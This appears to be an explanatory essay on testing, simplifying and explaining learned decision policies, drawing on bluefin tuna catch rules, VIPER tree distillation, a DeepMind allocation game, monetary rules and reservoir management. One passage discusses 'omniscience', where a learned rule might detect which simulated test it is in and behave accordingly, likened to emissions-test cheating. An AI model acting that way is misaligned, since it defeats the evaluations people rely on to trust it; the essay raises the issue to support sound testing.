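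People drew up the alternatives in the draft, but researchers at the University of Colorado have also used an evolutionary algorithm with the same simulator to search for shortage rules for Lake Mead. A reviewer could run the same tests on rules found this way, using new futures.

### How fisheries scientists test catch rules

Fisheries scientists have made this kind of testing a routine part of decisions and call it management strategy evaluation. They call each simulator of the fish and the fleet an operating model. The model tracks the exact number of fish, but the catch rule has no access to that number. It sets a catch limit using simulated survey results, which include the errors that scientists' surveys would have. The simulated fleet then fishes, the remaining fish grow and breed, and after two or three years the rule sets a new limit. A test covers at least 30 simulated years, and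 the scientists repeat it with different random events and in different operating models.

Atlantic bluefin tuna are a difficult case because their eastern and western stocks mix, so a boat on the American side may be catching eastern fish. ICCAT's scientists wrote a new population model to account for the mixing, using data from electronic tags, genetics and the chemistry of the fishes' ear bones. According to ICCAT, the work lasted from about 2015 to 2021.

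The operating models differ most visibly in recruitment, the number of young fish that join the stock each year. Recruitment is high in some models, low in others, and changes after ten years in a third group. The scientists put the most plausible models into a "reference grid" and tested every candidate rule on it. They used less likely but important cases as extra "robustness tests". ICCAT's *Report of the 2022 Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean Bluefin Tuna Data Preparatory* (2022) mentions that some of these tests let the relation between the surveys and the true number of fish change over time.

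ICCAT's members set two standards for the candidates in May 2022. One required at least a 60 per cent chance that, after 30 years, a stock would be big enough and the fleet would not be overfishing it. The other allowed at most a 15 per cent chance of a stock falling below 40 per cent of the size that supports the largest sustainable catch. The agreed text applies this limit "at, in principle, any point" in the 30 years, but the scientists checked only years 11 to 30, because some operating models start with a depleted stock that no rule could rebuild at once. That reason is fair, but someone who read only the standard would think the limit had been tested in the first ten years too.

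Both standards count shares of simulated futures, so the results depend on how much weight each operating model gets. For the western stock, models with high recruitment in years 11 to 30 carried 60 per cent of the weight, and some stakeholders worried that this was too optimistic. In May the scientists proposed an alternative weighting that would lower this to 50 per cent. Suppose a rule meets the 60 per cent standard's conditions in 75 per cent of the futures with high recruitment and 40 per cent of those with low recruitment (invented figures). It would pass with 61 per cent under the original weights but fail with 57.5 per cent under the alternative ones. For one real candidate rule, the scientists found that they had to tune it in almost the same way when they left out the group of models in which recruitment changes.

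The scientists also had to rank the candidates on catch, stability and safety, which conflict with one another. The members had asked them not to decide which of these mattered most. According to ICCAT's *Report of the 2022 Intersessional Meeting of Bluefin Tuna MSE Technical Sub-Group* (2022), the scientists therefore showed rankings under three sets of weights: one with equal weights, one that doubled the weight on safety and one that doubled the weight on catch. A health department choosing between policies A, B and C could also ask its modellers for rankings under different weights.

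### The neural-network candidate for bluefin tuna

Carruthers entered his neural-network rule in this contest in 2021. The candidate rules being developed at the time often allowed too little fishing when the stock was productive and too much when it was not, and Carruthers suspected that they weren't using all the information in the surveys. For instance, high catches in the east together with high eastern surveys might mean that many of the fish in the west had come from the east. A neural network can represent this kind of conditional reasoning, which a simple average of surveys can't.

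To produce data for the networks, he ran nine simple fishing strategies in the 96 operating models of the time, with 48 random futures for each, and took a single year from every simulation. The inputs for that year were the level, average and early trends of 13 abundance indices, the recent and average catches in both areas, and the year number. He set aside about 5 per cent of the cases for a final test. In that test, the networks' estimates of the quantity of fish were typically off by about 13 per cent in the east and 18 per cent in the west.

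Carruthers then compared the complete catch rule with two conventional types. BR came from Doug Butterworth and Rebecca Rademeyer of the University of Cape Town, and TC was his own. He tuned all the rules to leave a similar quantity of western fish after 30 years, so that none could look better simply by allowing heavier fishing. The neural-network rule adjusted catches to recruitment better than the others, so the final quantity of fish varied much less from one operating model to another. He shows this in charts of the spread of results but gives no single figure for it.

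Carruthers's paper explains why the networks' results in simulation might not carry over to the sea. Tests showed that the networks had not overfitted to the simulated data, but the test cases came from the same 96 models as the training cases. In some of these models, recruitment shifts in year 10. The modellers chose that year as an example, and a real shift could come in any year. A flexible rule trained on these models may learn to handle a shift in year 10 but do badly with one in year 20. Carruthers calls this an "unfair advantage" and says the concern grows with a rule's flexibility and number of parameters.

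He also discusses what fisheries scientists call omniscience, where a rule detects which test it is in and behaves accordingly. He compares this to the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests. He defends his networks by saying that he trained them only to estimate the quantity of fish and gave them no information about how the models were built.

This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't mention that the networks receive the year number as an input, so they could learn that something tends to happen after year 10. The day number in the AI Economist is the same kind of clue. Carruthers doesn't report a version without this input. He does propose the right remedy, which is to test on a separate set of operating models with, for example, a shift in year 20 or a different rate of natural deaths.

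### Why the neural network was missing from the final four

The neural-network rule remained a candidate for another year and a half. In 2021 Carruthers, who also held the contract for the testing software, refitted all the operating models to data up to 2019 and retrained the networks on them. According to his contract report, outside experts reviewed the code. By April 2022 tuning a candidate had become much slower and harder, and the scientists noted the burden on developers.

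In May 2022 the neural-network rule was one of eight candidates. The group worried that some candidates might be doing too well because their developers knew the operating models so thoroughly. The consultant who ran the tests, apparently Carruthers, had found no sign of this in any candidate, but two of the eight were his own rules. The group planned to compare candidates on the robustness tests only after it had identified the best ones, so it is unclear whether the neural network was ever included in that comparison.

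Two other candidates dropped out before July because they had trouble meeting the safety standard. ICCAT's *Third Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022) reports that the remaining six, including the neural network, met that standard and met or nearly met the other one. The agenda included a request for members' preferences among "simple, intermediate complexity, artificial intelligence" rules. The minutes record a discussion of how many abundance indices a rule should use, but no view on artificial intelligence. Most members did not want to exclude any candidate yet.

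By the second week of September, the neural network, AI, and one of the conventional rules, PW, were no longer candidates. The minutes, ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2022 Intersessional Meeting of the Bluefin Tuna Technical* (2022), say only that the two "were removed from consideration", without giving a reason or showing whether the developers withdrew them or the group dropped them. According to the same paragraph, all the developers were struggling to tune their rules to new targets. Carruthers's other candidate, TC, was not yet tuned accurately enough to compare with the rest, but it stayed in and became one of the final four, with BR and two others.

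Carruthers may have had time for only one candidate, expected members to reject a rule they couldn't follow, or found that the networks did worse on the new targets. Nothing in the minutes favours one explanation over another or shows that the neural network failed a test.

ICCAT adopted the BR rule that November and set the western catch limit for 2023 to 2025 at 2,726 tonnes (NOAA Fisheries, 2023). The neural network had beaten two types of rule, including BR, in the 2021 simulations. This doesn't show that ICCAT chose the worse rule, because BR's developers had revised it many times since then and the operating models had also changed. In *BR CMP as at end August 2022*, Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022) report that one late improvement, a method from Carruthers for smoothing catch limits, cut the variation in catches by about 25 per cent with hardly any loss in other respects.

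The question of omniscience had also come up for BR, because some of its settings changed over the first few simulated years. Its developers answered that these changes only eased the transition from current catches, and that the rule otherwise applied a constant fishing rate. Anyone could check that answer by reading the formula, whereas the group would have had to rely on further tests for the neural network.

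### When all the models share a fault

Testing a policy in 20 models is less reassuring if one team built them all from the same data and mostly the same equations. Suppose each model misjudges a policy's score by about 10 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the 20 scores will be off by only about 2 points. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, the average will be off by about 9 points, hardly better than a single model. The bluefin models are open to this objection, since they are versions of one population model fitted to largely the same surveys.

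Comparing policies works quite well for hand-written rules even when the models share a fault, because the fault may affect all the rules alike. The comparison is less reliable for a learned policy, because a fault that appears in every training model is the easiest for the search to exploit. The comparison will then favour the learned policy for the wrong reason.

A policy that responds to observations can cope with some errors in the simulation that nobody anticipated. If tuna die faster than every operating model assumes, survey results will fall and the policy will cut the catch, even if no one knows the cause. But this protection fails when the error affects the observations. Several of the bluefin indices come from catch rates on fishing boats, which could stay high while the fish decline if crews get better at finding them. Scientists have to test for that separately, as ICCAT's scientists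 did when they let the relationship between the indices and fish numbers change over time.

An agency could also make the models less alike by paying a team that had no part in the first one to build another from different data. It could then ask that team to look for conditions under which the policy fails. This is expensive, and the two models will still share some faults because the new team will have read the same textbooks.

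Scientists can also use new data to test whether a policy holds up. In 2025, tuna scientists had a new estimate of the western stock's size from a genetic method that measures how often sampled fish are close relatives. Fewer relatives imply more adults in the stock. The operating models behind the 2022 decision did not use such an estimate, so the scientists refitted the models with it and ran the BR rule again. ICCAT reports that they could not agree on whether the new evidence was enough to declare exceptional circumstances, which is the condition for reconsidering the rule's advice.

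## What a simpler policy costs and what it gains

The neural network was no longer a candidate when ICCAT's members voted, so they never had to choose between it and a catch rule they could work out on a calculator. An agency that does face this choice will want to know how much worse the simpler policy performs. It also needs to know specifically what it gains in return, because "easier to understand" is hard to weigh against more fish or fewer deaths.

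### From fixed rules to neural networks

The table shows six forms that the city's lockdown policy could take, with invented examples.

| Form | Example | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Level 2 for four weeks from 1 March | The whole course of action, in advance |
| Thresholds | Level 1 above 50 cases, level 2 above 150, level 3 above 300 | The action at any case count, and how near the count is to a change |
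| Linear rule | 0.005 × cases + 0.01 × percentage of hospital beds in use, rounded to the nearest level | The action, with a calculator, and how much each input contributes to it |
| Small decision tree | "Are cases above 150? If so, are more than 80 per cent of beds in use?" and so on, for up to a dozen questions | Every path from a question to an action |
| Large decision tree | Hundreds or thousands of such questions | The path behind one decision, but not the policy as a whole |
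| Neural network | Thousands of numbers, multiplied and added in layers | The action in one situation at a time, by running the program |

Each form can do something that a simpler one can't. The thresholds respond to the epidemic, which the fixed rule does not do. The tree can reserve restrictions for times when cases and bed use are both high, whereas the linear rule can only add the two effects together.

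The size of a policy matters as much as its form. The AI Economist's federal policy used a simple formula, but it had more than 10,000 weights. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly points out that anyone can trace the questions behind one decision in a deep tree, but nobody can do the whole calculation by hand. A reviewer who is told that a policy is a decision tree should therefore ask how many questions the tree contains.

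### Searching only among simple policies

The most direct way to get a simple policy is to search only among simple policies. This is easy for the city's three thresholds. If each can take one of 50 values, there are 19,600 possible rules, and a computer can try them all.

The number of possible trees grows quickly with the number of questions in them. If a tree has seven questions, and each compares one of ten inputs with one of 50 values, there are 500 options for each question and about 8 billion billion combinations, even before counting the choice of actions. Developers need more efficient methods than checking every tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises small trees directly, and reports that trees copied from a more complex policy are not the best available for their size.

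Many older methods grow the tree during training and, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), can't use neural networks in the process. This is a handicap on hard problems, where neural networks are often much easier to train than trees.

### Copying a neural network with VIPER

The other route to a simple policy is distillation from a neural network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method of this kind called VIPER, which produces decision trees. For the city, it would work as follows:

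1. Train the neural network in the simulator, and keep its estimates of the total score, Q, for each restriction level in each situation.
2. Run the network through some simulated epidemics, and record each week's situation and the level the network chose.
3. For each recorded situation, calculate how many points the worst level would lose compared with the network's choice. Then draw a new set of records at random, giving each situation a chance in proportion to that loss.
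4. Fit a decision tree to the new set, using a standard algorithm that looks for the questions that best predict the network's choice.
5. Run the tree through new simulated epidemics. Its mistakes will lead to situations the network would have avoided. Look up what the network would do in them, and add these situations and answers to the records.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, perhaps 80 times, and keep the tree that does best in a final test.

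The third step makes the trees smaller. Suppose the best level at 20 cases scores −400 and the worst −410, while at 290 cases the best scores −2,000 and the worst −3,000 (invented figures). VIPER will draw the 290-case record 100 times as often, because the gap between best and worst is 100 times as large. A small tree can't copy the network everywhere, so it should copy it where mistakes lower the score most.

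Counting how often two policies agree can be a very misleading way to compare their performance. In an example that Bastani and colleagues constructed, one policy matches the best possible policy in every situation but one, yet gets no reward because that situation is the only one where the right choice leads to the main reward. Another policy gets nearly the maximum reward even though it differs from the best one almost everywhere.

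In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, made up of 384 questions and 385 final actions, for a perfect score of 21. An earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER could score 20 with only 127 nodes, so the last point made the tree six times as large. One question was enough to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. But for a simulated running robot, the distilled tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to follow, and still scored 4 per cent less than the original network.

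*Iterative Bounding MDPs* points out that a distilled tree performs poorly when a tree approximates the network badly. VIPER also needs continual access to the network, which an agency may not have if it bought the policy from a company. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, propose a method that produces a simple policy, such as a linear one, from a fixed set of past records alone. Like VIPER, it concentrates on the situations where the choice of action matters most. Their motivating example is financial trading, where the choice to buy or not makes a large difference on only a few days.

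### Proving things about a tree

Bastani and colleagues were more interested in proving that their trees were safe than in reading them. They distilled a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in tests. Then they used a program that checks logical formulas to look for any starting position from which the tree could lose. The program found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball.

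The original network did not have this fault, so distillation had introduced it. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds. They could not rule out other faults in the network, because such proofs are much harder for networks. A different check, on the full game, measured how far a situation can change before the chosen action changes. This check took about three seconds per situation for a tree. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on each of four situations and timed out after an hour on a fifth situation.

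A city could use the tree alone to check that no path leads to level 0 when hospitals are more than 90 per cent full. To prove that hospitals never fill up, it would also need the equations of the epidemic, and the proof would be only as reliable as those equations. Similarly, Bastani and colleagues could not prove that their tree for the full game of Pong always wins, because they had no model of how that game works.

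The faulty tree had only 15 questions and had passed its tests. People can read a policy and still not foresee where its actions will lead.

### A one-line rule drawn from a neural network

People can also simplify a neural network by studying it and writing down the idea behind it. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind and tested the result on human volunteers. The figures below come from their preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024).

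Four people play a game with a shared pool of 200 flowers. In each round, a manager hands out flowers from the pool, and each player decides how many to return and how many to keep as earnings. The number of returned flowers grows by 40 per cent before they go back into the pool, which holds at most 200 and never recovers if it reaches zero. If the manager hands out all 200, the players have to return about 143 in total to refill the pool, so together they can keep 57 in every round. But each player can earn more straight away by returning nothing.

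The team began with three simple allocation rules, all versions of one formula:

offer to a player = w × R / 4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of the last round's returns)

R is the number of flowers in the pool. If w is 1, everyone gets an equal share, so players can return nothing and still receive flowers that others returned. If w is 0, each player's share depends entirely on what they returned, so a player who returns nothing once will never receive anything again. The third rule set w at 0.5.

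To build the simulator, the team recorded several hundred games in which people played under different values of w, then trained neural networks to imitate those people as virtual players. Another neural network, the allocator, learned by reinforcement learning to hand out flowers to the virtual players in a way that maximised their total earnings.

In the first experiment with new volunteers, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each of the three rules and 40 under the learned allocator. A game lasted up to 40 rounds, though the players did not know this. All four players were active at the end in 5 per cent of games under equal shares, 30 per cent under the mixed rule and none under proportional shares. The allocator kept at least one player active to the end in 65 per cent of games, and all four in 55 per cent of those. The preprint reports that players earned about 150 per cent more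 under the allocator than under proportional shares, the best of the three rules.

Earnings were also more equal under the allocator. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was just over 0.2 under the allocator and just under 0.4 under proportional shares.

The team then examined how the allocator behaved. It usually shut out players who returned nothing, but only for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The researchers also ran games with virtual players in which they gave the allocator false information about the size of the pool. It was more generous and more even-handed when the pool appeared fuller. They turned this into a rule in which w depends on the pool:

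w = (R / 200)^22

The researchers chose the exponent by trying about 100 values on the virtual players. The table shows what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the last round.

| Flowers in the pool | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | Less than 1 |

When the pool is low, the policy gives nearly everything to the players who refill it. When the pool is almost full, the policy gives everyone a share again, and that share is large enough for an excluded player to start contributing.

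The second experiment compared this rule with the allocator and with proportional shares. Players earned more under the rule and the allocator than under proportional shares, and earnings did not differ significantly between the rule and the allocator. Earnings were more equal under the rule than under the allocator. For the third experiment, the team retrained the virtual players and the allocator with data from 453 more groups, and ran 80 groups under each policy. Players earned somewhat more under the retrained allocator, but earnings were again more equal under the rule. The second experiment had about half as many groups per policy, so it may have been too small to detect a slight difference.

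Players in the third experiment said the rule was fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again. In the second experiment, the researchers explained to players how the hand-made rules worked, and if they did the same in the third, part of the preference may come from the explanation. The advantage is still real, though, because a government could explain a one-line rule just as easily.

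In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the retrained allocator but fell with proportional shares. The team did not test the one-line rule, so nobody knows whether players would have learned to do better under it too, or found ways to exploit it.

An agency could use a neural network in the same way, to find out what a good policy does, then adopt a rule that does roughly the same. This worked for Koster and colleagues partly because their virtual players predicted people's behaviour well, even under a rule not in the training data. Volunteers playing online for small sums are also easier to predict than taxpayers or fishing fleets.

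### Interest-rate rules in rival models

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared interest-rate rules in four models of the United States economy. Their preferred rule starts from the current interest rate and changes it by a simple formula:

change in interest rate = a × (inflation − target) + b × output gap

The output gap is how far the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. The economists tuned a and b to each model in turn, and also tuned more complicated rules that used extra variables or more past values. The simple rule did about as well as the complicated ones in the model it was tuned to, and it came close to the best attainable results in the other three. The complicated rules typically did poorly in models they had not been tuned to.

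In this case the simpler rules performed almost as well as the complicated ones and were clearly more robust. But the complicated rules had only a few extra terms, far fewer than the thousands of weights in a neural network. Carruthers's worry about flexible rules suggests that a neural network would be even less robust, but the study did not test that. It also tuned each rule to a single model, whereas developers can train a neural network on many models at once.

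The same three economists found that a rule can also be too simple. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (2003), they measured a rule's loss by how much inflation and output vary. Letting the rule respond to forecasts instead of current figures reduced the loss by at most 20 per cent, and by at most 5 per cent in three of the five models.

They then removed the output gap from the rule, leaving it to respond only to inflation and the previous interest rate. With equal weight on inflation and output, the loss rose by 11 per cent in one model, but became five times as large in the model built by the Federal Reserve's staff and 28 times as large in a small theoretical model. Seven of the ten published rules that the economists reviewed left out the output gap, on the theory that an inflation forecast already accounts for it.

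Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found that a rule that only stabilises wage growth performs nearly as well as the best possible policy and holds up well when the model's parameters change. But the best policy depends heavily on how the model represents wage contracts, so a simple rule that is robust to wrong parameter values can still depend on the model's structure.

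### Simple lockdowns that start a week late

Even a simple policy that comes close to the optimum can be fragile. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (Morris, Rossine and colleagues, 2020) looks for the best way to lower an epidemic's peak with restrictions that can last only a limited time. It uses the SIR model and assumes that each infected person infects three others at the start of the epidemic and stays infectious for 14 days on average.

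They proved that the best policy has two phases, unless the time allowed is very short. It first holds the number of infected people constant by continually easing restrictions as more people become immune. It then stops all transmission for the remaining time. No government could do this, because it would have to know the exact state of the epidemic and adjust people's behaviour from one moment to the next.

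A much simpler policy keeps restrictions equally strict throughout, so officials have to choose only how strict to make them and when to start. It does almost as well. Without restrictions, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak. Under either policy, 28 days of restrictions reduce this to under 15 per cent. The fixed policy works because infections spread more slowly as people become immune, so restrictions that only slow the epidemic at first later shrink it.

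The researchers also tried stopping all transmission for the whole period. When the period was 28 days, this kept the peak well under 20 per cent. With longer periods it fell further behind the other two, because nobody becomes immune during the lockdown and the epidemic resumes afterwards.

If any of the three policies starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no restrictions. Under these assumptions, the number of infected people grows about 2.7-fold in a week while nearly everyone is still susceptible, so most of the damage is done before the restrictions begin. Starting a week early also raises the peak, but by less, because the second wave comes later and grows more slowly.

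In a model by Morris and colleagues, mild restrictions throughout the epidemic reduced the harm from starting the main restrictions late. The mild restrictions cut transmission by 25 per cent, which lowered the initial weekly growth from 2.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. They helped little when the main restrictions started on time, so including them would hardly improve the results of a search that assumed perfect timing.

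The policies in this study follow a calendar. A threshold rule starts when cases reach a certain number, so a poor forecast can't make it start at the wrong time. But slow reports or approvals can still make it a week late, so simple policies need the delay tests as much as complex ones do.

### Whether a good simple policy usually exists

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people overestimate how much accuracy they lose by using simple models for high-stakes predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. When data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is probably simple enough for people to read. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. An agency that accepts this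 argument should search thoroughly for a readable model before using one that people can't read.

The argument is weaker for policies that make a series of decisions. A prediction model's mistake about one defendant doesn't affect its predictions about the others. But a lockdown policy with a 5 per cent chance of making a poor choice each week, independent of other weeks, has only a 7 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. Each poor choice also changes the case numbers the policy faces later. The tree for the running robot shows that a policy that is easy to represent as a network may need thousands of questions as a tree.

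Measuring how much performance a simpler policy loses is also harder. Researchers can test Rudin's claim on records of what happened to real defendants, but a policy's score comes from a simulator. A finding that the simple policy does just as well may therefore be true only in the simulator.

Still, the interest-rate and epidemic studies fit her argument, since very different policies had nearly the same results. In several cases where a simple policy did clearly worse, it left out something important. Equal shares didn't account for what players had returned, and the failed interest-rate rules left out the output gap. Carruthers suspected a similar flaw in the conventional tuna rules that his neural network outperformed in simulation. These results all come from simulations and laboratory games, so they don't show how often a simple policy would do worse in government.

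Developers who propose a neural network should also report the score of the best simple policy they could find. If that policy scores much lower than the network, they should study what the network does differently and try to add that to the simple policy, as Koster and colleagues did when they let w depend on the pool.

### How likely an error has to be

Sometimes a gap will remain. In the health department's table, policy A scored 15 points more than policy B if residents complied and 18 points less if compliance collapsed. Suppose A is a neural network trained in a simulator where residents comply, and B is a threshold rule. To keep the calculation simple, leave out the middle scenario. If p is the chance that the simulator is wrong about compliance, the network has the higher expected score when

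(1 − p) × 15 > p × 18

This is true when p is below 15 / (15 + 18), or about 45 per cent. The threshold changes if officials adjust the gain or the loss.

| Assumption | Gain if the simulator is right | Loss if it is wrong | Choose the network if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as in the table | 15 | 18 | 45% |
| Half the gain is an illusion caused by the optimiser's curse | 7.5 | 18 | 29% |
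| Having a readable rule is worth 5 points in itself | 10 | 23 | 30% |
| Officials notice the error in time to avoid a third of the loss | 15 | 12 | 56% |

The third row assigns readability a value in points. An agency that has to defend its decisions in court might set that value far above 5 points, while a dam operator who can override the program at any time might set it near zero. The calculation also weights every point equally, so a department that fears its hospitals will collapse should count the loss more heavily.

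The smaller the network's possible gain, the more reliable the simulator has to be. If the network gained 1 point instead of 15 and could still lose 18, it would be worth choosing only if the chance of error were below about 5 per cent. Few simulators of how people respond to a government are known to be that reliable.

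## Explaining a policy too complex to read

If an agency decides that a neural network is worth the risk, its officials still have to answer for what the network does. Suppose the city's network recommends restriction level 3 when everyone expected level 1. The mayor will want to know which observations led to level 3 and what would have to change to lower it. She may also ask whether the recommendation depends on an assumption the modellers made, such as a vaccine arriving in month 12, and how much weight shopkeepers' losses get relative to deaths.

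Methods for explaining a finished policy can help the mayor see which observations affected an action and what would change it. They mostly work by giving the policy different observations and recording what it does. The assumed vaccine date and the weight on shopkeepers' losses shaped the policy during training and aren't among its observations, so the mayor can learn their effects only if the developers change them and run the simulator again.

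### Three methods applied to one small policy

The invented policy below is simple enough to check by hand, so it is easy to see what each method does. Its inputs are weekly cases per 100,000 residents and the share of hospital beds in use.

| | Up to 80% of beds in use | More than 80% of beds in use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 150 cases | Level 0 | Level 0 |
| More than 150 cases | Level 1 | Level 3 |

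This week there are 290 cases and 84 per cent of beds are in use, so the policy chooses level 3.

Feature attribution calculates how much each input contributed to one action. A common version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. The analyst picks a reference week, in this example one with few cases and many free beds, for which the policy chooses level 0. She then replaces its values with this week's, one at a time. If she changes cases first, the level rises from 0 to 1, and changing beds then raises it to 3, so cases contribute 1 level and beds contribute 2. If she changes beds first, the level stays at 0, and changing cases then raises it to 3, so cases contribute all 3 levels. Averaged over the two orders, cases contribute 2 levels and beds contribute 1.

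How much credit each input gets depends on the reference week. If that week had many cases and free beds, all the credit goes to beds. Ten inputs can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually try only a sample of them.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis covers many weeks at once. The analyst draws a large number of combinations of observations, records the policy's action for each, and calculates how much of the variation in the action goes with each input:

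share of input i = Var(E[action | input i]) / Var(action)

E[action | input i] is the average action at a given value of input i while the other inputs vary. If the four cells in the table are equally likely, the action has an average of 1 and a variance of 1.5. The average is 0 when cases are low and 2 when they are high. These two averages have a variance of 1, so cases account for two-thirds of the variation. Beds account for a sixth by the same calculation. The last sixth comes from the interaction between the two, because full beds matter only when cases are high.

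At the peak of an epidemic, when cases are high every week, this policy varies only with beds. An official who had seen only the overall shares would then be watching the wrong number. The shares also depend on how the analyst draws the combinations. Treating the four cells as equally likely unrealistically assumes that hospitals are full as often in quiet weeks as in bad ones. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, a study of water rights in the Colorado River basin, warns that assumptions about the range and independence of uncertain factors could affect which factors appear most important.

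A counterfactual case is a small change in the observations that would have changed the action, and a program searches for the smallest one. For this week's level 3, it might find that the policy would have chosen level 1 if bed use had been 80 per cent and cases the same. To define "smallest", the analyst has to decide how a change of four points in bed use compares with a change of, say, 140 cases. The analyst should also discard changes that couldn't happen.

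The mayor can use this answer straight away, but the city could also reach 80 per cent by opening another ward. The policy would then relax restrictions even though the virus was spreading as fast as before. That may be reasonable if the extra ward has enough nurses, but if it has none, the search has found a way to game the policy.

### How reservoir policies use information

*What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2019) applies sensitivity analysis to policies for four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply water to farms and cities. The government's guidelines for them are a sequence of if-then rules. Slides from the team's later talk, *Conflict, Coordination, & Control* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2021), show one step in which a dam releases nothing while its reservoir is below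 a target level and otherwise releases a set minimum.

The researchers used direct policy search to find more flexible policies that use the same information as the guidelines. In simulation, these policies outperformed the guidelines on every objective. Since the information was the same, the advantage had to come from how the policies used it. The team therefore measured how sensitive the releases were to each piece of information at different times, rather than on average. They found that the optimised policies adapted their use of information to conditions and coordinated the reservoirs better. According to the slides, the guidelines coordinated the dams poorly and barely protected Hanoi against a once-in-a-century flood.

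The sensitivities also differed considerably between the optimised policies, depending on how each balanced the conflicting objectives. An explanation of a policy that favours electricity may therefore be wrong for one that favours flood protection, even though both came from the same search. An agency choosing between several policies needs a separate analysis of each.

Quinn and colleagues say that water managers tend to prefer simple rules because flexible ones are hard to interpret, so an analysis like this could make managers more willing to consider the better policies. But the analysis shows only what the policies respond to, not whether they respond well.

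### Assumptions and interests

According to the 2021 slides, the Red River team tested which assumptions mattered by creating 1,000 alternative versions of the basin, varying seven features of the river's flow and four of the demand for water. Average flow and its variation from year to year explained most of the flood failures, while water shortages depended mainly on demand from farms and other users. An analysis of how releases respond to reservoir levels could not have shown this, because the policy doesn't observe the average flow over the coming decades.

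The choice of objective can also matter a great deal. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) report in *Rival framings* that minimising expected flood damage may not be an effective way to prevent severe floods. In an invented example, one policy causes $10 million of damage every year, while another causes none for 99 years and $900 million in the hundredth. The second policy averages $9 million a year, so a search that minimises average damage will choose it. Residents could study a perfect account of how this policy responds to reservoir levels without learning that it prevents frequent small floods but allows a rare disaster.

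Nobody can reliably infer a policy's objective from its actions, because different objectives can produce the same actions. The mayor should instead ask the developers to retrain the policy with more weight on shopkeepers' losses and show her in which weeks the restriction level changes as a result.

### A neural network summarised as a mixture of three rules

An analyst can also distil a complex policy into a simple rule and study the rule, while the complex policy stays in use. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, tried this on a simulated game related to the flower game that Koster and colleagues ran with volunteers.

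A network links 50 simulated people, each with four neighbours on average. Each person is the centre of a local pool that they share with their neighbours. People choose whether to contribute, and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. The contributions grow by half, up to a cap, and an allocator divides each pool among its members. Anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute. When the allocator gave everyone equal shares, cooperation collapsed. When it gave shares in proportion to contributions, only about half the people kept contributing, and inequality was high. When the allocator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, more people kept contributing and inequality was lower.

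To explain the neural network, the researchers began with populations in which everyone has four neighbours. They set each input to zero in turn and measured how much the allocation changed. A person's accumulated resources had the largest effect, and contributions had a weaker one. Next, they took 40,000 recorded situations and described each allocation as a mixture:

share of the pool = w₁ × equal share + w₂ × share in proportion to contributions + w₃ × (everything to the person at the centre)

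The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. The researchers averaged them within 14 bands of local wealth. In the poorest band, the weight on equal shares is 0.40, so in a pool of five people, a neighbour who contributed nothing gets 0.40 × 20 per cent, or about 8 per cent. Two bands higher, the weight is 0.01 and the same neighbour gets 0.2 per cent. Judging by these weights, the neural network mostly rewards contributions but protects people where everyone is poor.

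This seems to conflict with the first test, in which contributions had a weaker effect than resources. The likely reason is that contributors' resources and contributions rise together, so the neural network can use one in place of the other. A contributor with four neighbours gives 5 units plus half of anything they own above 5. The first test also included hypothetical people who own nothing but still contribute, which can't happen in the simulation.

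On average, the mixture's shares differ from the neural network's by 0.7 percentage points per person, which is small compared with an average share of 20 per cent. The difference is largest in the poorest band, at 7 points, which is almost as large as the 8 per cent that the mixture gives to a non-contributor. This band contains about 5 per cent of the situations but about half of the total error. Errors matter most in this band because a bad allocation there can leave people unable to contribute again.

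Oin and colleagues then let the mixture run the game in place of the neural network. Over 200 rounds in the populations used for training, it produced levels of cooperation, wealth and inequality similar to the network's. Over 20,000 rounds in new populations, it did well only where everyone had the same number of neighbours. A second mixture, whose weights also depend on how many neighbours the person at the centre has, kept cooperation high in all four types of population, whereas cooperation under the neural network later declined in two of them.

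The second mixture may therefore be the better policy, but it poorly predicts how the neural network behaves in those two types of population. Anyone who relied on it would have expected cooperation to last. Running a summary in place of the policy is a useful test of whether the summary could replace it, but similar scores don't prove that the two act alike.

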